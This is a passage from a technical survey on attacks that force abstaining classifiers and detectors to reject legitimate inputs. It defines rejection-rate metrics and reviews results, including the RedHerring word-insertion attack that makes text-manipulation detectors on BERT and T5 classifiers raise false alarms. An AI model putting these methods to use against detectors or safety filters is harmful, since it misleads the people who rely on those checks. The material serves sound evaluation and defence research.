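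The same study then trained one detector on its attack pages. On pages where harmless notices replaced the malicious pop-ups, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one agent and 76.7% with the other. So even the false alarm rate on legitimate pages depends heavily on which pages the evaluators choose, and an attacker would choose those most likely to cause an alarm.

### Should a rejection be free?

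Laidlaw and Feizi argue that abstaining is much safer than giving a wrong answer, both in driving and in medicine, where a model that suspects an attack can withhold its diagnosis and tell the user that further tests are necessary. They score a system by its natural error plus λ times its adversarial error. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system misclassifies or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the system accepts and misclassifies them. If λ is 10, reducing the adversarial error by one percentage point offsets ten points of extra natural error. The score doesn't penalize rejections forced by an attacker, whatever the value of λ.

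Miller and colleagues give another reason to reject suspicious inputs. Some attackers send a classifier many inputs to learn how it works, and a refusal reveals less to them than a label would. Miller and colleagues also point out that a well-designed biometric login denies access whenever it is uncertain about the person. Refusing is the cautious action there, and the owner has already accepted that it will inconvenience some legitimate users.

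Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, describe abstaining as potentially better than a wrong decision but worse than a correct one. They penalise it only on unaltered inputs, but add that other definitions are possible. They prove that enlarging the region where a two-label classifier abstains, while keeping its decision boundary fixed, raises the error on unaltered inputs and lowers the error on altered ones. The larger region can also make forced rejection easier, which neither error measures.

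Free rejection also appears in learning theory. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a learner that makes predictions one at a time on randomly drawn examples mixed with ones an adversary has inserted. The learner is penalized for wrong labels and for abstaining on randomly drawn examples, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

Chen and colleagues reply that a system should not reject slightly altered inputs that it could have classified correctly. Pang and colleagues observe that adversarially trained models classify more than half of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 correctly, so a system that rejects inputs merely because someone altered them will discard many correct answers. They therefore try to reject inputs that the model is likely to misclassify, whether or not anyone has altered them.

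It is reasonable to assume that rejecting an attacked input does no harm when only the attacker needs the answer. But a patient whose scan has been altered by an attacker still needs a diagnosis, and further tests take time and may carry risks. Since the same system can face both situations, an evaluation should report forced rejections separately from accepted errors and let the system's owner decide how much each matters.

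One way to combine rejections and wrong labels in a single measure is to give each rejection a fixed penalty, c, and each wrong label a penalty of 1. Kato and colleagues start from this older rule and require c to be between 0 and 1/2 for a problem with two labels. If c were 0, the system could reject everything without penalty. If c were 1/2 or more, rejecting would never have a lower expected penalty than guessing, because a random guess is wrong only half the time. With a penalty of 0.2, the system should reject an input when its chance of being wrong is above 20%. An attacker who can force rejections on 60% of inputs then does as much damage as one who can cause wrong labels on 12%.

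### Defining the maximum rejection rate

Putting a cost on forced rejections requires knowing how many an attacker can cause. The maximum rejection rate at radius r is

M(r) = E[ max 1{ f(x′) = ⊥ } ],

where the maximum is over every version x′ within a distance r of x. For each input, the evaluator asks whether the system rejects any version within that distance. The input scores 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and M(r) is the average score. An input scores 1 even if the system accepts nearly all its altered versions, because the attacker needs only one that the system rejects.

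"Maximum rejection rate" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Chen and colleagues use the same mathematical expression as part of a larger formula but don't name it.

At radius 0, the maximum rejection rate, M(0), equals the clean rejection rate. Work on selective classification usually reports coverage instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the probability that the system accepts an input, so M(0) is 1 minus the coverage. The paper summarises a system by plotting its error against its coverage. Both are measured on unaltered inputs, so two systems with identical plots can have very different maximum rejection rates at any radius above 0.

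An input's rejection distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the system reject it, or 0 if the system already rejects it. Equivalently, M(r) is the share of inputs whose rejection distance is r or less. Laidlaw and Feizi's simple defence abstains within γ\* of the decision boundary, so if γ\* is 0.02, an input with a margin of 0.05 has a rejection distance of 0.03.

M(r) cannot fall as r grows, because a larger budget still permits all the smaller changes. The rejection rate during an ordinary attack, however, can fall as r grows, as it did in experiments by Sotgiu and colleagues and by Crecchi and colleagues.

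The formula does not contain the true label, y, so an evaluator can measure M(r) on unlabelled inputs, such as a day's photographs from a working system, whereas measuring accepted errors requires labels.

### Separating forced rejections from ordinary ones

The maximum rejection rate includes inputs that the system would have rejected anyway and inputs that it would have accepted with a wrong label, for which rejection may even be an improvement. A forced rejection, by contrast, takes away a correct answer. The following example shows the difference for 1,000 test images at a fixed radius.

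| Result on the unaltered image | Images | Images the attacker can get rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted with a wrong label | 100 | 80 |
| Accepted with the right label | 850 | 340 |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 |

The maximum rejection rate is 47% and the clean rejection rate is 5%, so the attacker causes an excess of 42 percentage points. To measure forced rejections, the evaluator counts only the rejected images that the system would otherwise have classified correctly. There are 340 of these, which is 34% of all the images and 40% of those the system would otherwise have classified correctly.

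The 40% figure best describes the risk to someone who would normally get a correct answer. The excess is a useful substitute when the inputs are unlabelled. A report should state which group of inputs it divides by, because the same attack on the same system can produce figures of 34%, 40%, 42% or 47%.

The same question arises for clean rejections. Chen and colleagues set their thresholds so that the system rejected about 5% of the correctly classified validation images on CIFAR-10. They let it reject a larger share of the misclassified ones, which seems reasonable, but the overall clean rejection rate can then be well above 5%. If the underlying model misclassifies 10% of the images and the system rejects half of those and 5% of the rest, the overall rate is 9.5%.

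*Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) also measures an increase over a normal rate, but for faults in malware detectors built into hardware, which rely on measurements from a processor's performance counters. The study simulates faults such as a flipped bit in a stored number, and labels a fault "denial-of-service" if it raises the false positive rate by at least 5 percentage points. The concern, as in Barreno and colleagues' work, is that operators may switch the detector off.

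In one detector with 25 possible fault sites, 44% of the faults met that definition. This excludes faults that also reduced the share of malware caught by at least 5 points, which Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues classed separately as "evasion". Their experiment damages the detector and leaves the programs it checks unchanged, so these figures don't measure how many rejections an attacker could force by altering inputs while the detector stays intact.

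The maximum rejection rate also does not predict how many inputs a working system will reject, because it is calculated as if the attacker could alter every input. If an attacker can alter only 2% of the inputs in the example above, and those inputs are typical, the overall rejection rate rises from 5% to about 5.8%. The owner might not notice the increase, even though nearly half of the people whose inputs the attacker alters get no answer.

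### One change for all inputs

If the attacker has to use a universal perturbation, the maximum and the average change places. The universal rejection rate is

U(r) = max E[ 1{ f(x + δ) = ⊥ } ],

where the maximum is over all changes δ of size r or less. The attacker first chooses one δ, and the evaluator then counts how many inputs the system rejects after adding it.

U(r) cannot exceed M(r). If the universal perturbation gets an input rejected, that input also counts towards M(r), since the attacker could have chosen the same perturbation for that input alone. U(r) is at least the clean rejection rate, because the attacker can leave every input unchanged.

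The gap between U(r) and M(r) can be large. In the linear example from the previous section, a change of 0.10 per feature moves a score by 2, which is enough to get an input with a score of 4 or −4 rejected. If half of the inputs score 4 and half score −4, an attacker who chooses a change for each input can get all of them rejected, but a universal perturbation can get only half rejected.

Evaluators should test a universal perturbation δ on inputs they did not use to find it. Otherwise they may measure how well δ fits one sample, which could overstate how well it works on the inputs a system will later receive.

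### How the rate relates to robust error

Standard robust error, which is used for classifiers without a reject option, is the share of inputs for which some version within ε gets anything other than the right label. If rejection (⊥) counts as wrong, it also applies to systems that abstain. R(ε) denotes this error, and A(ε) denotes the accepted-error rate, the share of inputs for which some version within ε is accepted with a wrong label.

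An output other than the right label is either ⊥ or a wrong label. An input therefore adds to R(ε) if the attacker can force a rejection, cause an accepted error, or do either one. It follows that

max(M(ε), A(ε)) ≤ R(ε) ≤ M(ε) + A(ε).

R(ε) equals the sum of the two rates if no input is vulnerable to both failures. It equals the larger rate if every input vulnerable to the less common failure is also vulnerable to the more common one.

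If the attacker can cause accepted errors on 250 of the 1,000 images, including 180 of the 470 that can be rejected, standard robust error is 54%, because 470 + 250 − 180 = 540. This is within the 47% to 72% range given by the inequalities. Robust error with detection counts the 250 accepted errors and the 50 clean rejections, so it would be between 25% and 30%, depending on how much those two groups overlap. Most of the images that the attacker can get rejected would not affect this second measure.

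For one common type of system, standard robust error, R(ε), almost determines the maximum rejection rate, M(ε). As shown in the previous section, if a system's confidence threshold is at least 1/2 and its probabilities change continuously, an attacker who can turn a correct answer into an accepted error can also force a rejection within the same budget. So only inputs that the system accepts with a wrong label before any attack can count toward R(ε) but not M(ε). If those make up 2% of all inputs and R(ε) is 54%, M(ε) must be between 52% and 54%.

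### Making the cost depend on the size of the change

Standard robust error penalizes a forced rejection as much as a wrong label, while robust error with detection doesn't penalize it at all. Chen and colleagues allow for penalties in between. Their rejection loss, ℓ(r), is the penalty for rejecting an input that the attacker has changed by a distance r. It ranges from 0 to 1 and never increases with r. They argue that a system should be able to classify an input correctly after a small change, but that rejection may be the best available response to a large one.

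The loss for rejecting an input takes two forms. The step loss is 1 for changes of up to α₀ε and 0 for larger ones, where ε is the attacker's full budget and α₀ is between 0 and 1. The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the change. It falls smoothly from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 at the full budget, and it falls faster when t is higher. Rejecting an input after a change of half the budget gives a loss of 0.25 if t is 2, but only about 0.06 if t is 4.

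The total robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss the attacker can cause on each one. If the attacker can cause an accepted error within ε, the loss for that input is 1. If the attacker can only force a rejection, the loss is ℓ(r), where r is the input's rejection distance, because the smallest change that forces a rejection gives the highest loss. For example, under the ramp loss with t = 2, an input with a rejection distance of 0.3ε and no possible accepted error has a loss of 0.7², or 0.49.

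This number depends on a choice of ℓ that the evaluator may have no good way to make. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve that works for many choices. For each α from 0 to 1, let s(α) be the share of inputs for which the attacker can do at least one of these things:

- force a rejection with a change of up to αε
- cause an accepted error with a change of up to ε.

At α = 0, only clean rejections and accepted errors count, so s(0) is robust error with detection. At α = 1, s(1) is standard robust error. Between these points, the increase in s(α) measures how many more inputs fail as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations to force rejections. Chen and colleagues call 1 − s(α) the robustness curve. A classifier with no reject option has a flat curve, because α affects only rejections.

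Their Lemma 1 shows how to get the total robust loss from s(α). If the rejection loss never increases, is differentiable almost everywhere, and falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε, then

total robust loss = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε).

For the ramp loss, this becomes t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα, an average of the curve weighted toward small values of α, where a rejection incurs a larger loss. For the step loss, the result is s(α₀).

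To see why the lemma holds, consider an input with a rejection distance of aε and no possible accepted error. It adds nothing to s(α) when α is below a, and counts fully when α is a or more. The weights from a to 1 add up to ℓ(aε), which is the input's loss. An input with a possible accepted error counts fully at every α, so it gets all the weight and its loss is 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the formula.

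### A worked example

Suppose that s(α) is 0.1 when α is below 0.25 and 0.6 when α is 0.25 or higher. Then 10% of the inputs fail even if rejecting altered inputs carries no penalty, and for another 50% the attacker can force a rejection with a quarter of the budget. If the budget is 8/255, as in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a quarter of it is 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

With the ramp loss, the weights below α = 0.25 add up to 1 − 0.75^t and the weights above it add up to 0.75^t. The total robust loss is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.75^t) + 0.6 × 0.75^t, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.75^t. This is about 0.381 if t is 2 and 0.258 if t is 4.

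| Cost of rejecting an altered input | Total robust loss |
|---|---|
| Always free | 0.100 |
| Step loss, α₀ = 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Fixed cost of 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Ramp loss, t = 4 | 0.258 |
| Ramp loss, t = 2 | 0.381 |
| Same as a wrong label | 0.600 |

All the rows describe the same system and attacker. In the row with a fixed loss, rejecting an unaltered input still has a loss of 1. The step loss misses the problem completely because it counts rejections only when the input has changed by at most a tenth of the budget, and the attacker needs a quarter. Chen and colleagues report step losses with α₀ set to 0, 0.05 and 0.1. All three losses would be 0.1 here, but the ramp losses they report would reveal the problem.

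The choice of rejection loss can also change which system looks better. A classifier with no reject option and a robust error of 0.3 has a total robust loss of 0.3 under every rejection loss. This is lower than the example system's total when t is 2 but higher when t is 4. Publishing the whole curve lets readers compare systems under the rejection loss that fits their own application.

Even the whole curve does not give the exact maximum rejection rate. In the example, the attacker must be able to force rejection on the 50% of inputs that start to fail at α = 0.25, but may be able to cause only accepted errors on the other 10%. The maximum rejection rate at the full budget could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 60%. An evaluator who runs the attacks already knows which images the system rejected, and could report the exact count without extra work.

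A good argument against making rejection cost less for larger changes is that a person who gets no answer loses the same thing whether the attacker changed each pixel by 2 brightness steps or by 8. If people can still read the altered sign easily, the larger change hardly justifies rejecting it. Chen and colleagues' assumption makes more sense when a large change makes the right answer hard to find, but pixel distance does not measure this well. They acknowledge that the cost could also depend on the input. For denial of service, the maximum rejection rate at a few stated radii is easier to interpret than a ramp loss, because it gives every rejection within the radius the same weight.

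### What attacks and certificates can establish

The definition of M(r) covers every version of an input within distance r, which is far too many to check. An attack can miss a version that the system would reject, so it gives only a lower bound on the maximum rejection rate for the inputs tested.

Certificates give an upper bound on M(r). If a proof shows that the system accepts every version of an input within r, that input cannot count towards M(r). Suppose an attack finds rejected versions of 550 out of 1,000 images, and certificates prove that no such versions exist for another 300. The maximum rejection rate for these images is then between 55% and 70%, because the status of the remaining 150 is unknown.

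The certificate has to cover rejections. A proof that the system never accepts a wrong label gives no upper bound on M(r), since the system could satisfy it by rejecting every altered input. A proof that every version of an input gets the right label rules out both wrong labels and rejections. The upper bound may still be well above the true rate because, as Tramèr notes, a certified defence may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust.

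The lower bound can be just as far from the true rate if the attack is weak. The MNIST comparison in the previous section shows how much the choice of attack can matter.

An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results, including results from smaller budgets. If an attack finds a rejected version of an image within 0.01 but fails to find one at a budget of 0.02, the image still counts as rejectable at 0.02. Subtracting the clean rejection rate from a lower bound on M(r) gives a lower bound on the excess, because measuring the clean rate requires no search. But s(0) depends on a search for accepted errors, and if that search misses some, s(1) − s(0) may overstate the share of inputs open only to rejection.

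Some defences use a search to decide whether to reject. Laidlaw and Feizi's simple defence runs an attack on each input and abstains if it finds a different label within γ\*. The attack can miss such a label, so the working system may accept inputs that the ideal rule would reject. The evaluator should attack the working system, including its imperfect search, because that is what users will depend on.

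A randomised defence can make an attack look far more effective than it is if the evaluator counts rejections that happen by chance. If a system rejects any given input with a probability of 1% on each run, an attacker who tries 200 altered versions has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one rejection. Tramèr's definitions assume a deterministic system, and Chen and colleagues' defence is deterministic. For a randomised system, the evaluator should run the attacker's chosen version several more times and report how often the system rejects it.

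Both bounds apply only to the inputs in the test. Chen and colleagues measure robustness on 1,000 images from each dataset. If an attack gets 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen images rejected, its success rate on similar images has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This margin does not account for the possibility of a better attack, and in the MNIST comparison a better attack made a difference of more than 50 points.

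## How often do these attacks succeed against published defences?

Few researchers have counted how many rejections an attacker can force on published defences. Chen and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough count for images. They retrained five abstaining classifiers on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset.

Two of the five were models trained with AT and TRADES, each with an added confidence threshold. The others were CCAT, ATRR (Pang and colleagues' method), and RCD, which has an explicit abstain class (Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2021).

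Chen and colleagues set the thresholds to reject 1% of the correctly classified validation images on MNIST, and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They then attacked each system at two budgets. The smaller matched the training budget, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. The larger was 0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on the others.

### CCAT and the ranking of defences

CCAT gave the most extreme result. On MNIST at the larger budget, its "robust accuracy with detection" (100% minus the robust error with detection) was 75.50%, while the other four systems scored 0%. Its clean rejection rate was only 1.82%, but the attack could make it reject 99.30% of the images using changes of 0.02 or less.

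CCAT's failure rate rises sharply when rejections of slightly larger changes count as failures. It failed on 24.5% of the images when rejecting an altered image never counted as a failure, and on 25.2% when a rejection counted only if the attacker had changed each pixel by 0.004 or less, about one of the 255 brightness steps. When rejections counted for changes of up to 0.02, about five steps, it failed on 99.4%.

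Tests on clean images would not have revealed the problem. On all three datasets, CCAT was the most accurate of the five systems on the clean images it accepted, with 99.90% on MNIST, 99.04% on SVHN and 93.18% on CIFAR-10. It rejected clean images about as often as the other three systems with a threshold, or less often.

The table shows how the scoring rule affects the failure rates of all five systems at the smaller budget. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images on which the system failed when rejecting an altered image did not count as a failure. The second also counts images that the attacker could get rejected using at most 5% of the budget.

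| System | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with threshold | 6.0 → 6.1 | 47.1 → 47.2 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| AT with threshold | 8.4 → 8.5 | 53.9 → 53.9 | 50.0 → 50.1 |
| ATRR | 8.8 → 8.8 | 55.2 → 55.2 | 51.2 → 51.3 |
| RCD | 13.5 → 13.5 | 66.2 → 66.2 | 53.3 → 53.3 |
| CCAT | 16.8 → 92.6 | 54.7 → 100 | 72.3 → 100 |

On SVHN, the choice of rule reverses the ranking of CCAT and RCD. When rejecting altered images adds nothing to the loss, CCAT does better, with a total robust loss of 0.547 against RCD's 0.662. When rejections after small changes do add to the loss, CCAT's rises to 1.000 and RCD's stays at 0.662. CCAT also falls behind ATRR, which it narrowly beats under the first rule.

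This reversal occurred in only one of the six combinations of dataset and budget. In four of the others, CCAT was already the worst of the five when rejection carried no penalty. In the remaining one, MNIST at the larger budget, CCAT stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 75 percentage points to less than one.

The SVHN and CIFAR-10 results also may not hold when the altered image is saved as an ordinary file. Five percent of the budget on those datasets is 0.4 of a brightness step, which is too small a change for such a file to store. An attacker who has to save the image must change pixels by whole steps, and Chen and colleagues did not limit their attacks in this way. Whole-step attacks might well succeed too, but the experiment does not prove it. This limitation matters much less on MNIST, where the changes were several steps in size.

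CCAT had also looked strong because its designers tested it with a weaker attack. Chen and colleagues ran that attack, a version of PGD, on SVHN at the larger perturbation budget and measured 62.3% robust accuracy with detection. Their own attack, which tries every wrong label in turn, reduced this to 9.1%. The drop comes from misclassified inputs that CCAT accepted, so its apparent advantage on SVHN did not come only from leaving rejections unpenalised.

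### Why the other systems' results barely change

A forced rejection raises the loss only if the attacker could not already cause an accepted error on the same image. On CIFAR-10, attacks caused accepted errors on half of the images for the AT and TRADES models with thresholds, so forced rejections could raise the loss only on the other half. On MNIST at the larger budget, attacks caused accepted errors on every image for both models, so forced rejections could not raise the loss further.

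A flat loss is therefore weak evidence of a low maximum rejection rate. If the confidence threshold is at least 1/2, an attacker who can turn a correct answer into an accepted error can also force a rejection within the same budget. The maximum rejection rate of these two systems on CIFAR-10 could therefore be near 50% or higher at the full budget, even though their losses hardly changed.

The images on which the attack failed to produce an accepted error are better evidence. On MNIST at the smaller budget, the TRADES model with a threshold failed on 60 of the 1,000 images when rejections of altered images didn't count as failures. Counting rejections of images changed by up to 0.06 added only three failures. With CCAT, counting rejections of images changed by up to 0.015 added 758. This is probably because AT and TRADES tend to keep a model's confidence high on altered images, whereas CCAT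 lowers it.

Attacks do force rejections in the adversarially trained models when the changes are larger. Without a threshold, the AT model misclassified 15.3% of the MNIST images under attack at the smaller budget. Adding a threshold can turn some of these wrong labels into rejections, but it cannot correct them. So at least 15.3% of the images must fail at the full budget if every rejection counts as a failure, compared with 8.4% when rejections of altered images don't count. The difference of about seven percentage points consists of images on which the attack found a way to cause a rejection but not an accepted error. Almost none of these images failed at a fifth of the budget.

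RCD's loss was the same to three decimal places under all ten rejection losses that Chen and colleagues tried at the smaller budget, and it rejected no clean images on MNIST or SVHN. It seems to have learned to classify without using its abstain class, which would explain why changing the rejection loss made no difference. Its training rule makes this plausible. One term rewards the right label on altered images and another accepts either the right label or an abstention, so a model that gets the label right satisfies both.

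On CIFAR-10, RCD rejected 2.07% of the clean images, so it did use the abstain class there. Almost all the images that the attacker could get rejected must have already failed for another reason.

These results are weak evidence about the published version of RCD. Its designers trained it with a technique for proving robustness, which Chen and colleagues replaced with ordinary PGD attacks because they were not studying proofs. Chen and colleagues also used small networks and ran every experiment only once, so a difference of one or two images in 1,000 between two systems means nothing. CCAT's collapse, however, is far too large to be an accident of one run.

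### Lowering confidence without changing labels

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced ACE, an attack that makes small changes to inputs to lower a model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. The model's labels stay the same, so an owner who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. ACE takes a single step along the gradient of the confidence. If that changes the label, it halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

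The evaluation of ACE used all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. EfficientNet, one of the models tested, normally labels about 78% of them correctly. With full access to the model and a limit of 0.005 on the change to each pixel, little more than one brightness step, the attack made the model's most confident labels the least accurate, and almost all of the top 20% by confidence were wrong.

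The attack also worked without access to the model's parameters. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten other models and queried the target model only for its labels. On ResNet50, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from about 7% to 44% at the same budget.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, an abstaining classifier with a separate output that determines whether it accepts an input. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 77.8% of clean images and got 0.67% of those wrong. At a budget of 0.005, attacking the acceptance output directly raised that error rate to 7.72%. Attacking the ordinary label probabilities raised it more, to 8.29%, even though the system did not use them to decide what to reject.

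These figures imply that the attack forced some rejections, but they do not give a rate, because Galil and El-Yaniv kept the share of accepted images at 77.8% when they measured the error under attack. The attack raised accepted errors from about 0.5% of all images to about 6.4% (8.29% of accepted images), which is nearly every image the model gets wrong. Since the number of accepted images was fixed, the extra wrong answers must have displaced right ones, so about 6% of all images lost a correct answer that the system would otherwise have given.

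A deployed system would keep its threshold fixed and let the share of accepted images change. Because ACE lowers the confidence of almost every correct answer, it could then force many more rejections. ACE requires knowing which answers are right, but an attacker who wants only rejections would have an easier task, because they can lower the confidence of every answer.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE, whereas forced rejections had a small effect on Chen and colleagues' AT models. These results can both hold because the studies measured different things. ACE succeeds if it puts right answers below wrong ones in the confidence ranking, even if none of them crosses a particular threshold, while a forced rejection requires the input to cross the threshold that the owner has set.

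### Out-of-distribution detectors

An attacker can make an out-of-distribution detector reject a familiar image or accept an unfamiliar one. Only the first is a denial of service, but many evaluations combine the two.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed ALOE, a defence that trains on altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested ALOE and other defences again with stronger attacks. Some earlier evaluations had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, and some had left the familiar images unaltered, so they didn't test whether an attack could force the detector to reject them. The ALOE evaluation had used a perturbation budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

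Azizmalayeri and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255 and attacked the detector's own score. They ran three tests, altering only the familiar images, only the unfamiliar ones, and then both. They report that almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing when the attacker could alter both kinds. Only the first test, on familiar images, concerns forced rejection. For ALOE and another defence, OSAD, they plotted the scores before and after the attack, and the scores of the familiar images shifted drastically even when the attacker altered only those images.

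They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen familiar image a lower suspicion score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but cannot show how many images a working system would reject.

For example, suppose every familiar image has a suspicion score of 0.2, every unfamiliar image has a score of 0.9, and the system rejects anything above 0.3. If an attacker raises the familiar images' scores to 0.4, the system rejects all of them, but the AUROC is still 100% because they still score below every unfamiliar image. A high AUROC under attack therefore does not rule out a complete denial of service, although a low one is a bad sign.

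Newer studies have tested forced rejection more often, though they still report it mostly through AUROC. *HALO*'s AUROC, averaged over several datasets, was 8.99 points higher than the next best method's under attacks on familiar images alone. The advantage was 6.79 points when the attacker altered only unfamiliar images and 5.44 when both were altered. *HALO* also points out that two older defences, ACET and ATOM, trained only on altered unfamiliar images, which left them open to forced rejection.

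*RODEO* (2025) raises the scores of normal inputs and lowers those of outliers in the same test. This is a demanding test, but a single result from it doesn't distinguish rejected legitimate inputs from accepted outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for classing adversarial examples as out-of-distribution. It reports each detector's average result across five attacks and one test without an attack, so a detector that does badly under one attack could still get a good average.

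Research on the problem is still active, and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* proposed another defence in May 2026. For a system's owner, the most useful addition to such studies would be the share of familiar images that an attacker can get rejected at the threshold the system actually uses.

### False flags on text

Rusert tested forced rejection directly in 2025, on detectors of manipulated text. The RedHerring attack assumes a website that checks posts automatically. A classifier may reject a post outright. A detector checks the remaining posts for manipulation, and a human moderator reviews any that it flags. The moderator sees the text, the classifier's label and the detector's verdict.

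The attacker hopes that repeated flags on correctly labelled texts will lead the company to pay for a new detector or stop using detectors. In one of Rusert's examples, a spammer sends harmless messages that set off the detector until the company abandons it, and then goes back to sending disguised spam. Rusert's other example, hate speech, fits the scenario less well, because if the classifier correctly labelled a post as hate speech, the site could reject it before the detector checked it.

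RedHerring adds words to a text as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and record how much the classifier's probability for its label falls.
2. Take the word whose removal caused the largest fall, and put a blank next to it.
3. Use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest words for the blank.
4. Try the suggestions in order. If one makes the detector report an attack while the classifier's label stays correct, stop.
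5. If none does, keep the suggestion that moved the detector's score furthest, and repeat from step 2 with the next word.

Rusert uses the classifier to choose where to add words. The detectors query the classifier, often several times per text, so ranking the words by their effect on the detector would take many more queries. One added word is often enough to trigger the detector. In a film review that said the formula felt "fresh", inserting "more" before that word did so.

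The experiment covered news articles (AG News) and three sets of film reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2), with up to 1,000 texts from each. Each dataset had three main classifiers, all of them variants of BERT. Rusert tested three detectors, which all examine how the classifier reacts when the text changes:

- WDR removes words one at a time and looks for a pattern in how the classifier's scores change.
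- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms, and flags the text if the classifier's probability for its original label falls by more than 0.05.
- UAPAD adds a universal perturbation to the input, and flags the text if the label changes.

The table averages results over the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. Rusert reports the detectors' accuracy, counting any flag on these texts as an error, so the percentage flagged is 100 minus the accuracy.

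| Detector | Unaltered texts flagged | Texts flagged after the attack | Fall in detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 24.5% | 63.2% | 38.7 points |
| FGWS | 17.3% | 79.6% | 62.3 points |
| UAPAD | 23.4% | 62.4% | 39.0 points |

Rusert also lists "false positive rates" for the attacked texts, but most match the fall in accuracy rather than the share of texts flagged. For FGWS with one classifier on IMDB, the listed rate is 77.4%, although the detector flagged 90.9% of the attacked texts.

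The classifiers' average accuracy rose by 3.0 points in the attacks on WDR, 7.8 on FGWS and 7.7 on UAPAD. RedHerring discards any word that would make a correct label wrong, but it can keep one that makes a wrong label right. The classifiers therefore labelled most of the flagged texts correctly. On Rotten Tomatoes, between 627 and 921 of the 1,000 attacked texts were both flagged and correctly classified, depending on the classifier and detector. These counts include texts that the detector would have flagged without the attack.

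Having to keep the classifier's label correct barely weakens the attack on the detectors. When Rusert removed this requirement in a test on AG News and Rotten Tomatoes, the detectors' accuracy fell by about as much as before. The main difference was that the classifiers' accuracy also fell, by about 4 to 6 points.

Short texts were generally easier to attack, probably because one extra word changes a short text more than a long one. WDR's accuracy fell by an average of 53.5 points on Rotten Tomatoes, where texts average 21 words, but by only 20.3 on IMDB, where they average 215. FGWS, however, had its largest average fall, 71.2 points, on IMDB.

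The detectors performed poorly even before the attack, which makes the results harder to apply to a real website. They flagged about a fifth of unaltered texts on average, and WDR flagged 45.2% with one classifier on Rotten Tomatoes. Few moderation teams could handle so many false alarms, so a site owner would probably raise the threshold. The attacker would then have to shift each text's detector score further. The image experiments used thresholds chosen to reject 1% or 5% of clean images, so the text and image results are not directly comparable.

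RedHerring also worked when the classifier was T5, a generative language model from Google. Across two of the film-review datasets, WDR's accuracy fell by an average of 68.4 points and FGWS's by 76.3. T5 dates from 2020 and is small by current standards, and Rusert had fine-tuned it to give one of two labels. The result therefore does not show how well the attack would work against a modern chatbot's safety filters.

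### Would a moderator lose trust in the detector?

Rusert asked three people to judge whether someone had modified each of 120 texts to trick a classifier: 40 altered by RedHerring, 40 altered by PWWS (an ordinary attack that aims for wrong labels) and 40 unaltered. They saw the labels from the classifier and the detector. The majority agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the PWWS texts and 87% of the unaltered ones.

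This supports the idea that people find the false flags unconvincing, but the test was small and the three judges agreed only moderately with one another. They also judged one text at a time. The attacker needs people to ignore the next alarm or switch the detector off, and Rusert did not ask the judges whether they would do either.

It is also debatable whether the flags are false, since someone did alter the RedHerring texts and a detector that reports manipulation is literally right. Rusert counts the flag as an error because the classifier still gives the correct label and the text's meaning is supposed to stay the same. That is reasonable for a moderator who wants to know if the label can be trusted, but a site trying to identify the accounts behind an attack might find the same flag useful.

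The attacks probably did not always preserve meaning. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, was between 90 and 98 on three of the datasets but only about 80 on SST-2. Even one added word can change the meaning, as in one of Rusert's examples, where a "somewhat flawed" treatment becomes a "somewhat heavily flawed" one.

### The confidence check

Rusert first retrained WDR on texts that RedHerring had altered, then attacked the new version. On Rotten Tomatoes, retraining raised the detector's accuracy under attack from 11.0% to 16.4% with one classifier, from 2.8% to 11.6% with another and from 4.0% to 12.4% with T5. The retrained detector still flagged more than four fifths of the attacked texts.

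A simpler defence, the confidence check, worked much better and needed no retraining. When the detector flags a text, the system ignores the flag if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a chosen value, C. The idea is that an ordinary attack has to lower the classifier's confidence to change the label, whereas RedHerring leaves the classifier alone.

Rusert tested the check on AG News with WDR and FGWS, and found that a C of about 0.9 gave the best balance. With FGWS, the share of RedHerring texts that the system flagged fell from 65.1% to 17.4%. But the system also missed more real attacks. Among PWWS texts that had fooled the classifier, the share that escaped detection rose from 3.2% to 11.1%. The results for WDR were similar but slightly weaker. Rusert did not test the check on UAPAD, which gives no detection probability.

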